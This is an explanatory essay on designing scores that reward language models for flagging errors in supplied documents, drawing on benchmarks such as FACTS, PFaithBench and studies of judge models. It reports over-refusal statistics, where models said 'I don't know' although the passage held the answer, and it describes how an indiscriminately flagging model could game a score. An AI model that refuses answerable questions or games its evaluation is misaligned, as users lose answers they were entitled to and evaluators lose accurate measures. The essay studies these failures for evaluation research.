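| Evaluation | The document conflicts with | Does the prompt raise the conflict? | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | The model's knowledge | No | Separate marks, including one for naming the conflict |
| Wang and colleagues | The model's knowledge | Yes | Detecting the conflict, locating it, giving both answers |
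| Cattan and colleagues | Other documents | Only in some versions | The response that suits the type of conflict |
| Liu and colleagues | Other documents | Only in some versions | Claims that the documents don't dispute, or that report both sides |
| Pham and Tran | The model's knowledge | Yes | Fewer wrong answers without a warning |

*Who's Who* (2024) assumes that an ideal model should recognise conflicts without help, so it gives models conflicting documents without mentioning the conflict. The models did much worse with these than with a single document. They generally did better when the documents gave more conflicting answers, which suggests that they more easily overlook subtle conflicts.

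The visitor with the misprinted leaflet has one document and doesn't suspect an error. Only the evaluation by Luo and colleagues covers this situation, because it tests whether a model points out, without being asked, that a document conflicts with the model's own knowledge. Qwen flagged conflicts at a high rate in Pham and Tran's evaluation, but their prompt required it to compare the two sources every time, so the result doesn't show what Qwen would do for this visitor.

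## Designing a score that credits a justified flag

Luo and colleagues mark six behaviours separately, so their results describe a model but don't provide a single score for ranking it or a reward for training it. The illustrative rule below turns similar judgments into points. It isn't a published standard, and the point values are examples.

### Separate scores for the document and the truth

Take the leaflet that gives 1899. An evaluator can ask two questions about any answer based on it:

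- Would a reader learn which year the leaflet gives?
- Would the reader end up with the true year?

A "yes" to one question earns the document point, and a "yes" to the other earns the truth point. An answer that silently follows the leaflet's error earns only the document point. An answer that silently corrects the error earns only the truth point, because a reader would assume the leaflet gives 1889. An answer that flags the error earns both points.

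The document question is narrower than the check in FACTS Grounding, which fails any sentence that the document doesn't support. The judge for the document question considers only what the answer conveys about the leaflet. If the model adds "construction finished in 1889" as its own knowledge, the truth question covers that claim, and its judge gets the reference year instead of the leaflet.

Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2023) measured the two properties separately in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*. They defined correctness as the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response, and faithfulness as the share of the response's words that appear in the supplied passage. On questions from Google users, Llama 2 scored higher than Flan-T5, an older model, on correctness (59.3 to 54.0) but much lower on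 faithfulness (69.4 to 94.0). An average would have hidden this difference, and Adlakha and colleagues urge researchers to stop reporting a single overall score. Their faithfulness measure wouldn't suit flags, though, because most of a flag's words don't come from the passage.

FACTS Multimodal, the image test in the FACTS suite, also uses two verdicts: coverage, which requires a response to include the essential facts, and no-contradiction, which requires it to contradict nothing. A response counts as accurate only if it passes both. Cheng and colleagues report similar accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro (46.9%) and GPT-5 (44.1%), but Gemini did better on coverage (67.7% to 59.9%) and GPT-5 on avoiding contradictions (64.7% to 58.8%). Measured against human ratings, the judge had a macro-F1 of 72.3 on coverage and 78.2 on contradictions.

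An evaluator could likewise require both points for the leaflet question, so that only the answer that flags the error passes. But a model that repeats the error would score the same as one that silently corrects it, and a single mistaken verdict would make a good answer fail. Reporting the two scores side by side avoids both problems.

### A correct and an erroneous version of each document

A model that disputes every document would do well on a test made up only of erroneous ones. Adlakha and colleagues found a similar problem with refusals. They told models to reply "I don't know" if the passage didn't contain the answer. On questions from Google users, Llama 2 declined 97.8% of the time when the passage was irrelevant, but it also declined 57.8% of the time when the passage did contain the answer. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 98.4% and 47.4%.

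The remedy is to give every question two versions of its document that differ only in the planted error. For example, 1889 appears in one version of a leaflet and 1899 in the other, and the model answers the same question about each in separate conversations.

In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, PFaithBench, on this principle. It pairs a passage that contains the answer with a nearly identical one that lacks it. The model should answer when given the complete passage and say "I don't know" when given the other. The strictest score counts a question only if the model does both and its answer is correct.

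A model that is more accurate on complete passages can do much worse on this score. Of the 39 models tested, Qwen3.6-27B in its reasoning mode was the most accurate on complete passages, at 81.4%. But it declined only 43.4% of the time when the answer was missing, and it handled both versions properly on 33.8% of questions. With reasoning off, it was slightly less accurate on complete passages (78.5%) but handled both versions properly on 55.2% of questions.

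A test of flags would need to pair correct passages with erroneous ones. PFaithBench pairs complete passages with incomplete ones, but it also has both the original passage and a counterfactual one for 791 questions taken from ConFiQA. Zhang and colleagues treat both versions as sufficient and credit the planted answer when the passage is false. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, declined to answer 13.9% of the time with the original passages and 45.8% with the false ones. Some of the extra refusals may have been a response to the falsehood, but they all count as errors, and "I don't know" wouldn't tell a user what was wrong with the passage.

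Pairing matters even more in training. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on multi-step questions with complete passages and single-step questions with incomplete ones. The model apparently learned to tell the two sets of questions apart. It answered 63.4% of multi-step questions whose passages lacked the answer, and declined 61.7% of single-step questions whose passages contained it. Training on the opposite combination reversed the pattern. Training on complete and incomplete versions of the same questions raised the share that the model handled properly in both versions from 30.0% to 61.0% for multi-step questions, and from 39.5% to 75.3% for single-step ones.

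If a developer takes correct documents from the web and has a language model write the erroneous ones, the model being tested might learn to flag machine-written prose rather than errors. Both versions therefore need the same origin. The planted errors should also range from absurd to subtle, since models flag absurd ones far more readily.

The evaluator also has to check that each model can give the true answer without a document, as Luo and colleagues did.

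### Points for flags and a penalty for false alarms

A third score gives a flag $b$ points if the disputed claim is wrong and subtracts $c$ points if the claim is right. An answer without a flag gets 0.

Suppose the model puts the probability that the claim is wrong at $p$. The expected score from flagging it is

$$pb - (1-p)c$$

which is above 0 when

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

With $b = 1$ and $c = 3$, flagging raises the expected score only if the model's confidence that the document is wrong is above 75%. The penalty that Wei and colleagues suggest for wrong answers in SimpleQA works the same way.

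Only the ratio of $b$ to $c$ affects the threshold. If $c$ is three times $b$, one false alarm cancels three justified flags, which may suit a tourist leaflet. In an emergency department's protocol, missing an error could be much worse than rechecking a correct line, so $b$ might be set at 3 and $c$ at 1, which lowers the threshold to 25%. One way to decide when to lower it is to use Luo and colleagues' definition of a high-stakes task, which is one where the text will reach a defined audience through an institution or profession, so that people act on it as vetted information.

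The penalty also deals with a model that flags everything. If a share $e$ of the documents is wrong, that model averages $eb - (1-e)c$ points per document. With $b = 1$ and $c = 3$:

| Behaviour | Half the documents wrong | A tenth wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flags every document | −1.0 | −2.6 |
| Never flags | 0 | 0 |
| Flags only the wrong ones | +0.5 | +0.1 |

Without the penalty, flagging everything would score as well as flagging only the wrong documents.

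Real models fall in between. At the rates that Pham and Tran measured for Qwen (76.9% of false facts flagged and 12.7% of correct ones), a model would average about +0.19 points if half the documents were wrong and −0.27 if a tenth were. It would outscore a model that never flags only if roughly a third or more of the documents were wrong.

This exposes a problem with the paired design, in which half of all documents are wrong. Suppose a model's memory disagrees with 90% of wrong documents and 5% of correct ones. When it encounters a disagreement, the probability that the document is wrong is

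$$p = \frac{0.9e}{0.9e + 0.05(1-e)}$$

In the paired test, $e$ is 0.5 and $p$ is about 95%, so the model should flag the claim. If a tenth of the documents in a collection are wrong, $p$ is about 67%, and the same disagreement no longer justifies a flag at the 75% threshold. If one in a hundred is wrong, $p$ is about 15%. A model trained only on pairs would probably raise too many false alarms in ordinary use.

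Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in training, where more examples of declining reduced unsupported answers but also made models decline when they should have answered. An evaluator can keep the pairs and give the correct versions more weight. If a tenth of real documents are wrong, each correct version should count nine times as much as its erroneous version. But this requires an estimate of the error rate $e$, which presumably differs greatly between contracts, web pages and lab reports.

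### Adding the scores together changes the threshold

Developers who want a reward for training need a single number, and the obvious choice is to add the scores. That changes when flagging pays. Assume that the model's own answer is right whenever the document is wrong. If it follows the document, it earns the truth point with probability $1-p$. If it flags the claim and gives its own answer, it earns the truth point with probability $p$, along with the expected flag score. It earns the document point either way. Flagging now pays when

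$$p + pb - (1-p)c > 1-p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > \frac{1+c}{2+b+c}$$

With $b = 1$ and $c = 3$, the threshold falls from 75% to 67%. Raising $c$ to 5 restores the 75% threshold. Reporting the scores separately, as Adlakha and colleagues advise, makes this adjustment unnecessary, which is a practical reason to do so at least for published results.

Silent correction is never the best policy under the combined score. If the document is wrong with probability $p$, silent correction earns $p$ points on average, while following the document earns $2-p$. The two are equal only when the document is certain to be wrong ($p=1$), and in that case flagging the error earns 3.

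### The flag has to name the disputed claim

A model should not earn the flag points by adding "it is worth checking this date" to every answer. General caution like this probably loses little or nothing under the original FACTS Grounding prompts, but here an answer counts as a flag only if it identifies the disputed claim and states that the claim is wrong or may well be. Advice to check another source does neither, so it scores 0 with both versions of the leaflet.

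The answer "The leaflet gives 1899, but I remember 1889, and I can't tell which is right" counts as a flag. It earns the flag points and the document point but not the truth point.

The judge prompt in *Hidden Commitment* (2026) makes a similar distinction for questions with two contradictory documents. The judge receives the accepted forms of each document's answer and decides whether the response explicitly points out the contradiction, whether it mentions both answers, and whether it still effectively chooses one. One label is reserved for "weak" cases. Giving the judge both answers should make it easier to tell a specific flag from a vague one, and an evaluator could do the same with 1899 and 1889.

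In a long document, each flagged claim is scored separately. A model that disputes five statements when only one is wrong earns 1 point for the correct flag and loses 12 for the other four. This discourages indiscriminate flagging, but an error in the answer key can also cause a model to lose points for a justified flag. A person should therefore check the flags on documents marked correct before the evaluator subtracts points.

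With all the parts in place, these are the scores for one pair of leaflets, with $b = 1$ and $c = 3$:

| What the model does with both leaflets | Document points (of 2) | Truth points (of 2) | Flag score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the year, with or without attribution | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Repeats the year and adds general caution | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Always answers "1889" from memory | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Flags the wrong leaflet only | 2 | 2 | +1 |
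| Disputes the year in both | 2 | 1 | −2 |

The last row assumes the model gives 1889 as the true year when the leaflet prints 1899, and some other year when the leaflet is right.

The model that flags the error in the leaflet comes out ahead on the document and truth points alone. The flag score is still useful because it credits the uncertain answer and penalises a model that casts doubt on a correct document before giving the right year. It gives no extra credit for attribution, so an evaluator who thinks "according to the leaflet" helps readers would have to score that separately.

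### Judges that grade by their own beliefs

All of this depends on judge models that can apply the rule to false documents. A judge model that has the true year may wrongly mark "the leaflet gives 1899" as inaccurate.

*Judging Against the Reference* directly tests for this kind of failure. The researchers replaced the reference answers to questions from four datasets with false ones, then had 13 judge models grade responses using the SimpleQA prompt. A response that matched the false reference should have passed. In one case, the reference and the response both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge reasoned that the reference was incorrect and the answer should be Shere Khan, so it failed the response.

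The table gives the percentage of matching responses that judges accepted on two of the datasets, NQ-Open (questions from Google users) and SciQ (science questions). A random swap used another answer of the same type from the dataset, and a plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5.

| Judge | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
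| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 71.2% | 14.0% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 80.7% | 32.1% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50.6% | 96.0% | 14.7% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 98.2% | 99.3% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 99.8% |

The problem matters even with a judge as good as GPT-5, because judges can also err in the other direction, by passing a true response when the reference is false. With randomly swapped references on SciQ, GPT-5 did this about 8% of the time and the reasoning version of Qwen3 about 25%. Larger models weren't consistently more reliable.

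Better prompts helped only partly. On SciQ, GPT-4o's overall grading accuracy dropped 48.7 points when a random swap replaced the true reference. Telling it to rely on the reference cut the drop to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason first increased the drop to 66.2 points, although this helped with plausible swaps. The drop almost disappeared when the new reference matched what the judge already believed, which is strong evidence that the judges' own beliefs caused the failures.

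These experiments used false reference answers, not false documents, so they don't measure how a judge would score the leaflet. They do suggest that a judge is more likely to get the document score wrong than the truth score, because the document score requires it to accept an accurate report of a false claim. The truth score should be fairly reliable, since the reference year is true and a well-informed judge will agree with it.

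The flag score can avoid most of the problem because the evaluator planted the error and knows which leaflet is wrong. The judge only has to decide whether the answer disputes the leaflet's year, not whether the flag is justified. A short program can then add $b$ or subtract $c$.

Even that simple verdict has to be accurate, because the penalty magnifies the judge's errors. If the judge misreads 5% of ordinary answers about correct documents as flags, a model that never flags anything loses an average of 0.15 points per correct document. If the judge misses 5% of justified flags, a perfect model loses an average of only 0.05 points per erroneous document.

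*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to expect such mistakes. Its benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, contains 2,000 pairs of responses based on supplied passages. A judge has to pick the better response in each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Random choices would be right both times on 25% of the pairs. The best of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's o1, was right both times on 55.3%.

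When the passage contained the answer, o1 correctly preferred the response that answered the question over a refusal on 96.0% of the pairs. When the answer was missing, it correctly preferred the refusal on only 48.4%. For o3-mini, the figures were 95.2% and 34.4%. Xu and colleagues suggest that judges are biased towards responses with substance. A judge with this bias might credit a flag that supplies the true year but undervalue a model's honest admission that it can't tell which year is right.

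A judge can reach the correct verdict without applying the right criterion. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations that six judges gave for their correct verdicts. Average accuracy fell by about 20 points when a verdict counted only if the reason was also right. GPT-4o may have misread some explanations, but the gap is too large to dismiss. For the leaflet, a judge might credit a flag because the answer sounds careful, and then give the same credit to an answer that expresses only general caution.

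A majority vote among three judges rarely beat the best of the three, and taking ten verdicts from the same judge had little effect. Giving the judge only the relevant criterion, instead of the full set in order of priority, helped modestly, and some of the largest gains were on questions that couldn't be answered from the passage. Asking only whether the answer disputes the leaflet's year is therefore sensible but may not be enough. The test used models from early 2025 or before, and newer judges may do better.

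An evaluator should compare the judge with human raters separately for each kind of answer and each version of the document. If flags are rare in the sample, overall agreement could be high even when the judge misreads most of them.

### When the document is newer than the model

Suppose this year's leaflet gives a new closing time, but the model learned last year's. If the model flags the new time as an error, that is a false alarm and should lower its score by $c$ points.

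A test built only from the pairs described so far would never catch this mistake. The model can answer every question in it correctly from memory, so whenever memory and document disagree, the document is wrong. A model could get a perfect flag score by disputing everything that doesn't match its memory, and would then dispute every new closing time.

The test therefore also needs correct documents about facts that changed after the model's training. A good answer might be "The leaflet gives 7 p.m. I had 6 p.m., but the leaflet is probably more recent." This answer accepts the leaflet's time, so it isn't a flag and earns both the document and truth points. The judge has to distinguish it from an answer that mentions both times but accepts the remembered one, which is harder than checking whether both appear.

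Judges' own beliefs may interfere less with grading on these items. In *Judging Against the Reference*, false references harmed grading less when the question concerned a fast-changing fact, perhaps because the judges held weaker beliefs about it.

The main drawback is upkeep. Each new model may already have learned last year's changes, so evaluators have to keep finding newer ones and can't give exactly the same test to two models trained a year apart. They also can't make useful erroneous versions of these documents. If the new closing time were misprinted, for example, the model would have no way to detect the error.

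### Contested facts

Some questions, such as when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, have no settled answer to put in the key. If a document gives one of the disputed dates as fact, the evaluator should leave out the truth score. An answer that reports the document's date and notes that other sources give a different one should earn $b$, while an answer that says the document is wrong should lose $c$.

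Crediting an answer for flagging a disputed claim requires people to establish that the disagreement is real, which takes longer than looking up a date. It also creates an incentive to call facts disputed when they aren't, so the same test needs correct documents that state settled facts, where an answer that invents a dispute counts as a false alarm. Leaving contested facts out would take less work, but the test would not measure how models handle documents that present one side of a real disagreement as settled.

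### Fiction and hypotheticals

A novel might say that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. If a reader asks when the tower opened in the story, the answer is 1899, and a warning about the real date is a false alarm. The warning would also be a false alarm in reply to "Suppose the tower had been finished in 1899. How old would it have been in 1914?", where the answer is 15 years.

But if someone supplies the novel and asks when the real tower was finished, a model is right to point out that the novel differs from history. The evaluator has to label each request and document together, because a flag can be justified for one question about a page and not for another.

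Besides the extra labelling, there is a risk that a model penalised in training for correcting fiction will learn to treat implausible documents as fiction. Mo and colleagues found models inventing interpretations that made absurd medical treatments sound reasonable, so the risk isn't remote. The developer would have to include factual documents with equally strange errors alongside the stories. A model that silently followed those errors would lose the points for flagging them, and the developer could add a penalty if a stronger deterrent were wanted.

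### Users who want only the document's content

If the visitor asks "What year does the leaflet give?", 1899 is the correct answer and should earn both the document and truth points. Briefly flagging that the year is wrong does no harm, because the visitor still gets what they asked for. The simplest treatment is to neither reward nor penalize the flag.

If the instructions explicitly rule out comments or outside knowledge, however, the flag should incur the penalty $c$, even though it is true. Someone might be extracting dates from a thousand leaflets into a spreadsheet, where an extra sentence would spoil the entry. Zhang and colleagues are similarly strict in PFaithBench. Their prompts tell models to answer only from the passage, and they count a true answer that the passage doesn't support as "leakage" of the model's own knowledge. This is a reasonable way to measure whether models follow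 the instruction.

If the model follows the instruction, a wrong year can go into the spreadsheet without a warning, even when the model could have supplied one. A developer could reduce this risk by providing a separate field for remarks, so that the date column contains "1899" and the remarks column explains the discrepancy. The evaluator could then score the date on whether it matches the document and score the remark as a flag. The remarks would help only if the software displayed them to someone who could correct the spreadsheet.
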